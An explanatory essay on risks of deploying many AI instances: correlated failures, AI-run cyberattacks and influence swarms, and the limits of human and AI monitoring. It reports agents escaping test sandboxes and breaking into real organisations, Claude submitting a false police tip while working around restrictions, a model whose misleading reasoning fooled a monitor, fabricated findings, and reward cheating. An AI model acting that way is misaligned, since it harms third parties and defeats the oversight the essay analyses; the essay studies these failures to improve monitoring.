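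Applicants may lose their second chances as well. In a simulation by Kim, Garg and colleagues, 20 employers each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for a job. If the employers had chosen at random, the share of applicants with no interview anywhere would have been:

0.75<sup>20</sup> = 0.3%

When each employer used a different language model, it was about 20%. Some of those applicants were surely unsuitable, and 20 good human recruiters would have rejected them too. But as *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) points out, applying to more places protects people much less when those places make the same mistakes.

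Raghavan has since become more sceptical about part of the case. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that monoculture makes it more likely that someone is shut out everywhere. One reason is that employers still have posts to fill. In a second simulation, every firm could hire one person and each applicant could accept one job. The applicants who found work got jobs they liked better when all the firms used the same model, because those the model favoured had several offers to choose from. The firms did worse, because the best applicants were more likely to go unhired. Monoculture in hiring therefore does real harm, but it is hardly catastrophic. Monoculture is more dangerous when many failures at once do more harm than the same failures spread over time.

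### Ten thousand instances and one flaw

Suppose 10,000 instances each have a 0.1% chance of failing on any given day. The expected number of failures is 10 a day, however the failures are related:

10,000 × 0.001 = 10

If 10,000 instances each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing on a given day, an average of ten fail per day. If the failures are independent, between 4 and 17 instances fail on about 39 days out of 40, and the chance of more than 30 failing on a given day is less than one in ten million. An operator can therefore prepare for almost every day by hiring enough people to deal with 30 failures. If all the failures come from one shared flaw, none fail on 999 days out of 1,000, and all 10,000 fail on the remaining day, about once every three years.

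The operator could divide the work equally between two models.

| Cause of failures | Most days | Chance that at least 5,000 fail | Chance that all 10,000 fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent faults | About 10 failures | Practically zero | Practically zero |
| One flaw in one model | None | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Unrelated flaws in two models | None | About 1 in 500 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

If copies are split evenly between two models that fail independently, failures come twice as often, but each is half as bad, and half the copies are nearly always still working. The evidence on correlated errors suggests that two leading models do not fail independently. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that counting suppliers may overstate how diverse a system is. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) reports that,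 in simulated financial markets, the errors of two capable models from different companies were more closely correlated than those of two weak models from the same company.

A shared flaw meets the third test here, as it did with the instances that replaced the hundred clerks. Long periods without failure make the problem worse, because after two such years the operator with the shared flaw will seem to have the more reliable system, and may well have let the repair staff go.

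### The CrowdStrike outage

Many copies of a program can fail together even when no AI is involved. On 19 July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to computers running Microsoft Windows. The update made CrowdStrike's software try to read a 21st piece of data where there were only 20, and the error crashed the computer. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by Microsoft's estimate about 8.5 million computers had already failed. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. Many of the computers could not restart properly until a technician deleted the faulty file by hand.

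Human work isn't fully independent either. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programmers wrote separate programs to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than independent programs would have, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. So correlated failure is an old danger, and an AI system that replaces ordinary software may add little to it. An AI system that replaces 10,000 people adds a great deal, because even people with similar training differ more than copies do.

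A shared component that makes decisions can also fail by making the same wrong decision in every copy, which CrowdStrike's software couldn't do. The computers that software crashed showed a blue screen and stopped. If 10,000 instances start to refuse a certain kind of valid insurance claim, they keep working, and each refusal looks like any other. An office that handles three such claims a month has no reason to suspect a problem until somebody compares its records with other offices' records.

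Trying the update on a few machines first would have exposed CrowdStrike's error within minutes, but testing a few copies of an AI model this way won't reveal a flaw in judgement that appears only in a situation nobody has met yet, such as an unfamiliar kind of banking panic. When that situation arises, all the copies may face it at about the same time.

Each copy's decision changes the situation for the others. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents and people chose between two roads after a shared warning. The agents kept avoiding the road that had been less crowded, even after long delays on the other one. Avoiding a road after a warning is sensible for any one agent if the others don't all do it. In one of Anthropic's runs, agents competing for a limited system sent 2.4 million job requests, and the system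 accepted 117. Simpler trading programs did something similar in the "flash crash" of 2010, which briefly wiped nearly $1 trillion off share prices.

AI may in one respect be easier to repair than the 8.5 million computers that crashed in the CrowdStrike outage. If the instances run in a few data centres, their supplier can replace the weights or change the instructions there, without sending technicians to each computer. This stops further bad decisions but doesn't reverse the ones already made. During the outage, some airline staff wrote boarding passes by hand. A company whose instances have all failed could similarly have people answer the telephones again, if it still employs anyone who knows how to do the job.

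## Whether attackers gain more than defenders from acting on many targets at once

Attackers and defenders can run copies of the same AI systems, but they may not benefit equally. An attacker willing to break into any one of a thousand companies needs only one of them to have left a gap, while each company has to find and close all its own gaps. Recent cyberattacks fit this argument fairly well. One person with AI can now attack dozens of organisations at once, and AI finds software flaws much faster than people repair them, though attackers have made little use of most of those flaws so far. The argument fits mass persuasion badly, because an attacker gains almost nothing from changing one voter's mind.

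### When one success is enough

Suppose an attack has a 1% chance of succeeding against any given company, and the results at different companies are independent. The chance of getting into at least one of *N* companies is:

1 − 0.99<sup>*N*</sup>

| Companies attacked | Chance of at least one break-in |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 30 | 26% |
| 300 | 95% |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% |

Each company's risk is still 1%, so an attacker gains from targeting many companies only if any victim will do. A criminal who wants a ransom can demand it from any company that left a security gap, but a spy who needs one ministry's files gets nothing from breaking into an unrelated business.

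The odds also change once an intruder is inside. Suppose the intruder has to take ten more steps to reach anything valuable, and the company has a 30% chance of noticing and stopping each one. The chance of completing all ten is:

0.7<sup>10</sup> = 2.8%

At this stage, a company needs to succeed only once to stop an intruder. But an attacker who gets inside 30 such companies still has a 58% chance of reaching something valuable in at least one of them. Good defences can therefore keep each company fairly safe even though an attacker with many targets will probably succeed against at least one.

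All these figures assume that the attack on each company succeeds or fails independently of the others. If the thousand companies use the same software, or the same AI model to watch for intruders, an attack that works on one may work on all of them.

### Thirty targets in 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators chose about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They had instances of Claude work on several targets at once, with separate records for each.

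Anthropic estimates that AI did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work. People mainly decided whether to move from one stage to the next. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the work. At that ratio, one person could direct about 25 such operations at a time.

Dividing the work also helped to hide its purpose. The operators lied to Claude about who they were and gave each instance a task that looked legitimate on its own, so an instance that handled only one step had little chance of recognising the crime.

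Most of the attacks seem to have failed. Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions, and if that means five, the attackers failed against five targets in six. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. It reported login details that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check everything, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Anthropic did not publish how many attacks failed because of Claude's errors and how many because of the targets' defences.

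### Fifty targets, and one person with 42

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026 in which much smaller groups worked in a similar way.

| Attacker | Targets | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | About 50 organisations | Obtained data or access at an education company, a retailer and a government agency |
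| One French-speaking activist | 42 political and related organisations | Got inside at least 14 |
| Russian-speaking criminal | About 30 AI companies in four days | Never reached the main goal, an unreleased Claude model |

The activist succeeded against a third of the targets, apparently a much higher rate than in the 2025 campaign. But political parties and think tanks may be easier to break into than banks. Anthropic also chose these cases because they were unusually notable, so they don't show how often AI-run attacks succeed in general.

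Another case shows that one success can be enough even when an attacker wants many victims. A criminal broke into a software supplier and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. AI agents did nearly all the work. None of those customers could have prevented the theft by improving the security of their own computers.

None of the operations relied on an entirely new technique. States have long employed teams of hackers who could do the same, so the attacks don't meet the first test for a new kind of risk. But one person can now do a team's work. Cheaper attacks also make it worthwhile to target less valuable victims, as cheaper watching does in the model of surveillance. People still chose the targets and decided what to do with the stolen data, and in several of the most serious break-ins a person directed every step.

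Most of the evidence comes from one company, which can see only the misuse of its own models. Google has reported a separate case in which criminals used AI to develop an exploit for a previously unknown flaw. HotHardware's *Google Detects First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit Used by Threat Actors* says Google's early discovery may have prevented mass use of the exploit.

Defenders have one advantage when attackers use a commercial model. Anthropic could investigate an entire campaign from its own records and ban the accounts behind it, whereas nobody could have watched every member of a human hacking team. Defenders lose this advantage if the attackers run a model with public weights on their own computers.

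### Why finding is faster than fixing

Organisations had recorded more than 100,000 software flaws in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026). Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, gives a count of 97,664, compared with 48,150 for 2025. The security company VulnCheck, which produced the higher count, attributes most of the increase to AI-assisted searches for flaws.

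Searching for flaws is easy to divide, because one AI instance can examine one part of a program without waiting for the others. Repairs are harder to divide, because they depend on the few people who know the program well enough to confirm that a flaw is real and that the repair doesn't break anything else. Suppose a thousand instances each find a flaw in an hour, and the program's only maintainer needs four hours to deal with each one. The repairs take 4,000 hours, or two working years. If AI drafts every repair and the maintainer needs only an hour to check it, the work still takes six months. The maintainer could let another AI do the checking, but it might overlook the same problems the first one did.

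Anthropic's search for flaws in open-source software, which anyone can inspect and volunteers often maintain, has produced a backlog of this kind. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gives these figures for 2 November:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude found | 37,966 |
| Possible flaws that outside security firms reviewed | 6,376 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
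| Flaws that maintainers fixed | 629 |

The outside firms judged 94% of the flaws they reviewed to be real, and Anthropic calls human review "the rate limiting step". Anthropic's detailed ledger gives a conflicting count of fixes. It marked only 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 as reported, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). By either count, maintainers had yet to fix at least 87% of the flaws Anthropic had reported. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) points out that Anthropic found almost 12,000 more possible flaws between 8 September and 2 November, while the ledger gained 15 fixes.

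Some reports also waste maintainers' time. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, examined 34 reports from Anthropic and found that 19 did not describe security flaws and six described minor ones. Anthropic sends some reports without outside review, so its 94% figure doesn't apply to everything maintainers receive.

Large companies have fixed far more. NDTV's *AI Is Finding Software Flaws Faster Than The World Can Fix Them* (2026) reports that Google released 3,686 security fixes for the desktop version of Chrome between January and October, compared with 270 in all of 2025. Microsoft fixed 4,265 flaws that require users to install an update, up from 1,209. Both companies can pay people to work on their own code, so the backlog in volunteer projects is partly due to a shortage of money and staff.

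A security fix protects only the devices that install it, and releasing it lets attackers study the flaw. About one in five Android phones that browse the web in India run a version for which Google no longer provides critical system fixes. Some products receive no fixes at all. Clubic describes a supermarket refrigeration controller whose manufacturer stopped issuing fixes in March. When VulnCheck published flaws in it, someone tried to exploit one within two hours of the details appearing in an American database.

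### Few of the flaws lead to attacks

Attackers exploit about 1.4% of recorded flaws, and this share has stayed roughly constant, so if the number of recorded flaws doubles, the number exploited doubles too. VulnCheck added 1,363 flaws to its list of exploited flaws in 2026. The American cybersecurity agency CISA, which keeps a much shorter list, had confirmed 283, up only slightly from 245 in 2025. Both 2026 counts may rise, because evidence of an attack often appears months later.

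Attackers have become faster, though. According to Clubic, the median time from a flaw's publication to its first known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026.

So far there is little sign that attackers prefer the flaws AI finds. The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited* (2026) reports that attackers had exploited 1.3% of AI-found flaws by July, the same rate as for other flaws. In *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026), a VulnCheck researcher concludes that AI was helping people find flaws more than exploit them.

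This may be partly because an attacker needs only one success. An attacker who can already get in with a stolen password has little use for another thousand flaws. Attackers need only a few flaws that work, while defenders benefit from each one they find and fix, so the number of flaws is a poor measure of which side has the advantage.

### Defences that don't require finding everything

Two groups searching the same program are increasingly likely to find the same flaws, so keeping a privately reported flaw secret is less useful. Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026) reports that Anthropic will respond by normally publishing serious flaws 30 days after reporting them, instead of 90, starting in January 2027. The change gives attackers less time to use a flaw before people running the program know how to guard against it,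 but it also gives overworked maintainers less time to fix it. Anthropic says it tries to send reports no faster than maintainers can handle them.

Repeated discovery also makes repairs more valuable, because a flaw that a defender finds and fixes is more likely to be one that an attacker would have used. If every search found different flaws, fixing the ones a defender found would do little to stop an attacker.

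Defenders can also protect themselves against flaws that nobody has found. In OpenSSH, a program for connecting securely to distant computers, Claude found code that strangers could reach before logging in, even where administrators had disabled the feature it belonged to. After Anthropic and the maintainers closed off this access, strangers could reach about a fifth less of the program's code, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic finds 94 cases where open-source projects drop security controls without warning* (2026). This reduces the risk from every unknown flaw in that code at once, as TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* explains, so defenders no longer have to find them all.

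According to Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting*, the company Cloudflare recommends another approach, in which organisations limit how far an intruder can move through their systems even when some flaws remain unrepaired. This is how a company gets the ten steps in the earlier example. It costs money and makes some work less convenient, but it doesn't depend on repairing every flaw in time.

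Francis deSouza, who runs Google Cloud's security business, expects that developers will eventually use AI to search for flaws as they write software, making code harder to exploit than ever. In *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever* (deSouza, 2026), he warns of a dangerous period before that happens. His optimism seems reasonable for new software and for companies that can afford repairs. It is much less convincing for the supermarket controller, which may stay in use for years without being repaired. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) argues that the outcome will depend on which side uses the tools more effectively, which may differ between organisations.

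Cyberattacks therefore meet the fourth test for a new kind of risk only for some defenders. Microsoft can mostly respond by doing more of what it did before. A volunteer project that can't hire reviewers may need a different kind of defence, such as removing code that strangers can reach. The owner of an abandoned product may have to disconnect it from the internet or replace it.

### Persuading people one at a time

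In cyberattacks, the attacker's main advantage is that breaching a few of many targets can be enough. Mass persuasion lacks this advantage, because a political campaign that converts one voter in a thousand achieves very little. The campaign would have to use AI to change many minds, and its rivals can use AI to argue the opposite.

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 people in Britain, in which 19 language models argued for positions on 707 political issues. The researchers measured agreement on a scale from 0 to 100 and compared it with that of a control group. Conversations with leading commercial models moved people by roughly 9 to 12 points. A conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a short written message from the same model, and more than a third of the effect remained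 a month later.

Tailoring the arguments to what a model knew about someone made surprisingly little difference, adding only about 0.4 points on average. Training models to persuade raised their persuasive effect by up to 51%, and changing their instructions raised it by up to 27%. The most persuasive models filled their answers with facts and evidence, but the changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

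In these experiments, answering a person's objections helped a lot, but knowing who the person was hardly helped. A machine that had read everyone's private messages might therefore gain little from them in a political argument, though the models in the experiments had far less information than that. The machine's advantage would be the number of conversations it could have at once. A million conversations of nine minutes each, the average length in the experiments, would take one person 150,000 hours, or 75 working years.

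But the participants had agreed to take part and were paid for it. Most voters have no reason to spend nine minutes arguing with a stranger's chatbot, and running more copies of the chatbot doesn't give voters more time. A shift of a few points on an opinion scale may also change very few votes.

### Crowds that don't exist

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2026), Schroeder and colleagues note that people judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it, so false personas could influence people without winning any arguments. Older networks of fake accounts tended to repeat the same messages, which made them easy to recognise, and running convincing ones took a large staff. Each AI agent can keep a consistent identity, remember earlier conversations, write in its own style and respond to real people, while all of them work towards a shared aim. One operator could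 make it look as if many people had reached the same view independently, then see which messages spread and adjust the rest.

A swarm of accounts makes better use of the three capacities than a million separate arguments, because the accounts support one another. Schroeder and colleagues warn that swarms could also harass critics and fill the internet with text that later AI models learn from. They explain how such a swarm could work but don't measure how much it would change what people believe.

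The available field evidence suggests that producing content for influence operations is much easier than getting anyone to read it. Anthropic's 2026 account of misuse describes nine such operations from several continents, and most of the content Anthropic found attracted little or no genuine engagement. A French advertising agency used Claude to help publish at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on some 70 fake news sites, and used more than 250 fake accounts to promote them. Anthropic found no evidence that the articles reached a real audience beyond the network. The operations with the widest reach used state broadcasters, which already had audiences.

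Anthropic stopped several operations before they had time to build an audience, and it can't directly track content after it leaves Claude. A swarm that spent a year building relationships might do better. So the evidence counts against the idea that a large number of accounts is enough on its own, but not against everything Schroeder and colleagues fear.

Persuasion is more like a cyberattack when the target is a particular person. In one of the nine cases, people working for an Iranian opposition group had Claude study about 8,400 posts by a real activist, then used it to impersonate the activist in live conversations with contacts inside Iran. Such an operation can succeed by deceiving one person with useful information. Detailed knowledge probably matters far more here than in the political experiments, because the deception depends on sounding like someone the contact knows.

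Defenders against fake crowds can't patch people against false impressions the way they patch software, so they have to find the fake accounts. Copies that work together sometimes leave clues. The French network's sites published nearly identical articles within three minutes of each other, and all used the same infrastructure. A swarm that varied its wording and timing would leave fewer clues, so a platform that tried to remove it would silence more real people by mistake.

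## Whether people can supervise machines that outnumber them

When a company replaces its call centre staff with a hundred AI instances, human attention no longer limits how many calls it can handle, but it still limits how many a supervisor can check. The supervisor can judge only one difficult case at a time, and will work no faster if the company adds another nine hundred instances next week.

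### What a few reviewers can see

Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, such as sending an email or changing a customer's record, and 100 of these actions are harmful. Reviewers check 500 actions a day, which they pick at random. The chance that they check any particular action is:

500 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.05%

The chance that they see at least one of the 100 harmful actions is:

1 − 0.9995<sup>100</sup> = about 5%

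On average, the reviewers would see one harmful action every 20 days, while the agents would take 2,000 in that time. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of a day's 100 harmful actions on the day it happened, they would have to check about 29,500 actions, which would take 59 times as many people. Random checks work much better for common problems. If 1% of all actions were harmful, the original reviewers would see about five harmful actions every day.

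An automatic filter that flags suspicious actions helps a great deal. If it flags 0.1% of actions, it produces 1,000 alerts a day, twice what the reviewers can read. If those alerts include 90 of the 100 harmful actions, reviewers who read half of them find about 45 harmful actions a day instead of one every 20 days. But if the company then runs ten times as many agents, the filter produces 10,000 alerts a day, of which 900 are real, and the reviewers still find about 45. The share of harmful actions they find falls from 45% to 4.5%, even though they and the filter work as well as before.

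Real cases can be rarer than this. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found six in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations, TechSpot reports. A random sample of 500 runs would have had about a 2% chance of including any of the six. The six runs each lasted 10 to 34 hours, so reading even one properly is slow.

That review missed a group of runs, and in August Anthropic found a fourth incident among them. In September, it explained that it had then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million. A person reading one per minute would need about 77 years of full-time work to finish those, so Anthropic had Claude review them. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

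At this scale, though not at a firm with 20 agents, supervision meets the fourth test for a new kind of risk, because hiring enough extra reviewers to restore the protection that human review provides would cost too much.

### How attention fades

The arithmetic holds only if reviewers recognise every harmful action they look at. During the Second World War, British radar operators tended to miss more signals as a shift went on, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth designed a test to find out why. Volunteers watched a pointer that moved around a blank clock face one step at a time and occasionally jumped two steps. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in the second, though the jumps were no harder to see.

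People can be even worse at watching a machine that usually works. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had volunteers operate a simple flight simulator while an automatic system monitored the engine and sometimes failed to respond to a fault. Volunteers noticed about 82% of these failures when the system's reliability varied during the session, but only about 33% when it stayed constant. They did much better when watching the system was their only task. So giving reviewers a single task should help, but people may scrutinize an AI system less as it improves.

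More recent research suggests that expertise doesn't reliably protect people from a machine's mistakes. In a 2025 trial, Ihsan Qazi, Ayesha Ali and colleagues asked 44 doctors in Pakistan to diagnose six written cases with suggestions from ChatGPT. All the doctors had taken a course on using AI. For half of them, the suggestions contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Those doctors scored about 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others. The trial was small, and a doctor with a real patient in the room might be more careful.

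Reviewers may also lose the skills they need to check the machines' work. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had begun to use AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without the AI, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. Something else may also have changed between the two periods, but the result is worrying for any plan that relies on people to take over when the machine fails.

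Human reviewers have made mistakes in AI training too. Models learn some skills through reinforcement learning, in which they attempt tasks and receive rewards for success. If a task rewards cheating, the model learns to cheat, so Anthropic uses automated monitors to look for flawed tasks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed tasks in training for longer. Anthropic doesn't say whether those reviewers were tired or rushed.

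### A false tip to the police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described several cases in which Claude did things it should not have done on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. The company considers the impact minimal. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026), most of the cases are examples of what Anthropic calls "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping.

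On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site that collects information about unsolved murders, and Claude submitted a false tip through its form. The tip was marked as spam, and no investigator received it.

Anthropic discovered the false tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia police*. Detection took 72 days and reporting another nine. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Most of it passed before Anthropic knew about the tip, so faster reporting would have shortened it only slightly.

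The delay is less surprising given how Anthropic had been checking its tests. It monitored some high-risk ones as they ran, but for the rest it generally had automated systems review a sample of transcripts afterwards. That kind of review can easily miss one form on one website. Filling in the form may also look like ordinary work, since people want agents to do that.

### Code and mathematics

At Google DeepMind, AI writes more than three quarters of the production code. About 88% of code changes in September 2026 still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to company figures in *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026). The share that staff handed over entirely to an agent rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September. A person still checks every change before release.

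That share will reach half in about three and a half years if it keeps rising by the same number of points each month, or in about 15 months if it keeps growing by the same proportion. Two figures are too few to show which is more likely, and neither measures how carefully anyone reads the code.

Human involvement of this kind is a safeguard, but it probably also slows the company down. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant acceleration of the company's AI research as a whole. Hale (2026), in *AI agents are great at writing new code*, calls reviewing the next bottleneck in software. As long as people have to approve every change, a company can produce code only as fast as they can review it, which will create pressure to review it less thoroughly.

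Mathematics has a similar problem. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions for each of the two editions before 2027. In November 2026, its public list of submissions for the 2027 edition had 1,665. If three reviewers each spend eight hours on a paper, the extra 865 papers add more than 20,000 hours of work, or about ten years of full-time work for one person. The list doesn't show how many papers relied on AI, but the programme committee says AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them.

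The committee responded with experimental rules. Nobody may submit more than five papers, and each paper needs a video in which an author explains the work. Submissions and their authors' names are public, so a careless paper can damage its authors' reputations even if the conference rejects it. Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

The video requirement is the most interesting of these rules because it takes some of the authors' own attention, and AI hasn't given them any more of that. A person can have an AI system write five papers in a week but still has to understand each one well enough to explain it. Reviewers can also watch a short video much faster than they can check a long proof. But someone can explain an argument fluently without noticing the mistake in it, so the proof still needs checking.

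### Using AI to monitor AI

The main answer to the shortage of human attention is to have AI systems do most of the monitoring and send people only the cases that matter. An operator can add monitors as it adds agents, so monitors, unlike human reviewers, can keep up with the agents.

The problem developed quickly at OpenAI in 2026. In March, the company's monitor for internal coding agents reviewed sessions only after they had ended (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*). In July, agents in one of its cybersecurity tests escaped their isolated environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had no monitors for misaligned behaviour running on that test.

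On 29 October the company described a much larger system in OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). For models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, it now monitors every reinforcement learning run, every evaluation and every environment in which a model uses tools, as Diario TI's *OpenAI* reports. It also monitors all internal use of Codex, its coding agent. The system has four layers, with the cheapest first:

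| Layer | What it does |
|---|---|
| Activation probes | Look for worrying patterns in the model's internal calculations |
| Reviewer model | Examines the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and use of tools |
| Investigating agent | Can read the agent's whole history and run code to reconstruct what happened |
| Automated investigation, for sensitive work | Compares the transcript with network records before deciding whether to alert a person |

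OpenAI sets the probes to catch as much as possible, even if that means many false alarms. It is still finding out whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, so it also sends the reviewer model a random 5% of what they don't flag.

In the example of a million actions a day, suppose the probes flag 5%. The reviewer model then receives 97,500 cases, including the random sample. If it and the investigating agent each forward one case in 20, about 244 reach people, who can check 500. If each of the three layers catches 90% of the harmful actions it examines, those 244 cases include about 73 of the 100 harmful actions. These percentages are invented, but they show how layers of monitoring could let the same few reviewers find most of the harmful actions instead of almost none.

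Speed matters as much as coverage. Anthropic took 72 days to notice the false tip. When OpenAI replayed the July incident with its new monitors switched on, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their environment, more than 30 hours before the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. A replay of a known incident is an easier test than a new incident, but the monitors were also quick in September, when a model in training reached the internet from an environment OpenAI had meant to seal. They flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

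### When the monitor makes the same mistake

If an agent does harm because its training gave it a mistaken idea of what is normal or allowed, a monitor with the same weights may well have the same idea and not recognise that anything is wrong. OpenAI built its March monitor with one of its own models, GPT-5.4 Thinking. Companies have good reasons to use their own models, since these are among the most capable available and using a rival's would mean showing that rival their confidential work.

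Adding a second monitor may add little protection if the monitors and the agent are copies that make the same errors. Suppose a monitor misses 10% of harmful actions, and its misses are unrelated to the agent's mistakes. Of 100 harmful actions it misses ten, and a second monitor that errs independently reduces that to one. Now suppose that in half of the 100 cases the monitors misjudge the situation exactly as the agent did. One monitor misses those 50 and 10% of the rest, or 55 in total, and adding the second reduces the total only to about 50.

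Anthropic found something similar when it tested its monitors on the break-ins from its cybersecurity tests. In the most serious one, Claude Mythos 5 kept stating in its written reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it was on the real internet. One type of monitor that reads an agent's reasoning afterwards would have missed this incident because it accepted the reasoning, though it caught the others. Anthropic's new monitors that can block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably.

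Identical weights may not have been the main problem, though. Anthropic showed separate instances of Mythos 5 the same pieces of evidence one at a time, without the earlier context. These instances were much more likely to conclude, correctly, that the system was real than the instance that had spent hours on the task. So a copy can be a useful monitor if it sees the facts before it sees the agent's explanation of them.

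A monitor that doesn't see an agent's explanation often misses the best clue to what the agent is trying to do. A company could use one monitor that sees the explanation and one that doesn't, or add evidence that doesn't come from the agent, as OpenAI does with network records. It could also use another company's model as a monitor, though models from different companies share more errors than one might expect. People remain useful here because they often make different mistakes from the models.

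More monitoring also creates more work for people unless the monitors can resolve cases themselves. In spring 2026, Anthropic's automated reviews of training tasks were finding problems faster than its staff could filter or fix them. Similarly, AI now finds software flaws faster than maintainers can repair them.

### Slower, more restricted or fewer agents

In April, Anthropic dealt with that backlog by stopping all changes to its training tasks for about a month. It flagged over 10% of the tasks and put those back only once someone had fixed them. OpenAI likewise paused reinforcement learning on its most advanced models after the September incident while it strengthened their isolation. A pause lets people catch up, but they fall behind again unless they also change how they work.

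Slowing only the dangerous actions delays much less work. If just 500 of the million daily actions are hard to reverse, such as deleting records or paying large sums, reviewers could approve each of them in advance and leave the rest to the monitors. They would then check every action in the most important category, instead of one in 2,000 of all actions. But the list of dangerous actions is hard to write, since few people would have thought to include a web form. Reviewers who approve 500 requests a day may also stop reading them properly.

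Removing an agent's permissions protects people even when nobody is watching it. An agent without internet access can't send a false tip, however badly it misjudges its task. After the October report, Anthropic cut off internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its safeguards and monitoring work, according to ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* also includes keeping models in isolated environments during research.

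Restrictions work only if they are actually in place. Anthropic's cybersecurity tests were supposed to have no internet access, and Claude was told there was none, but someone had misconfigured the environment. Restrictions also make agents less useful. The agent that books a boiler repair must be able to submit a form. Customers pay for agents that can act, so a company has less room to remove permissions from a product than from an agent in testing.

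The remaining option is to run fewer agents. Suppose the company in the example keeps only a tenth of them, and they take 100,000 actions a day, ten of them harmful. Reviewers who check 500 actions at random now have a 0.5% chance of seeing any given one, ten times as high as before. But their chance of seeing at least one harmful action is still about 5%, because there are a tenth as many to find. Limiting the number of agents therefore reduces the harm but does little to help supervisors discover that there is a problem. It improves detection more when the company also has a filter, because reviewers can read all of the alerts if there are only 100 a day.

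Anyone who adopts a limit alone is at a disadvantage to competitors who don't. STOC can apply its limit of five papers to everyone who submits, but a company that runs a tenth as many agents can't make its competitors do the same. Anthropic has called for an arrangement between governments and AI companies to control the pace of development, with some way to verify compliance. If such an arrangement limited the number of agents, inspectors would have to count each company's agents, which should at least be easier than checking what all of them do.
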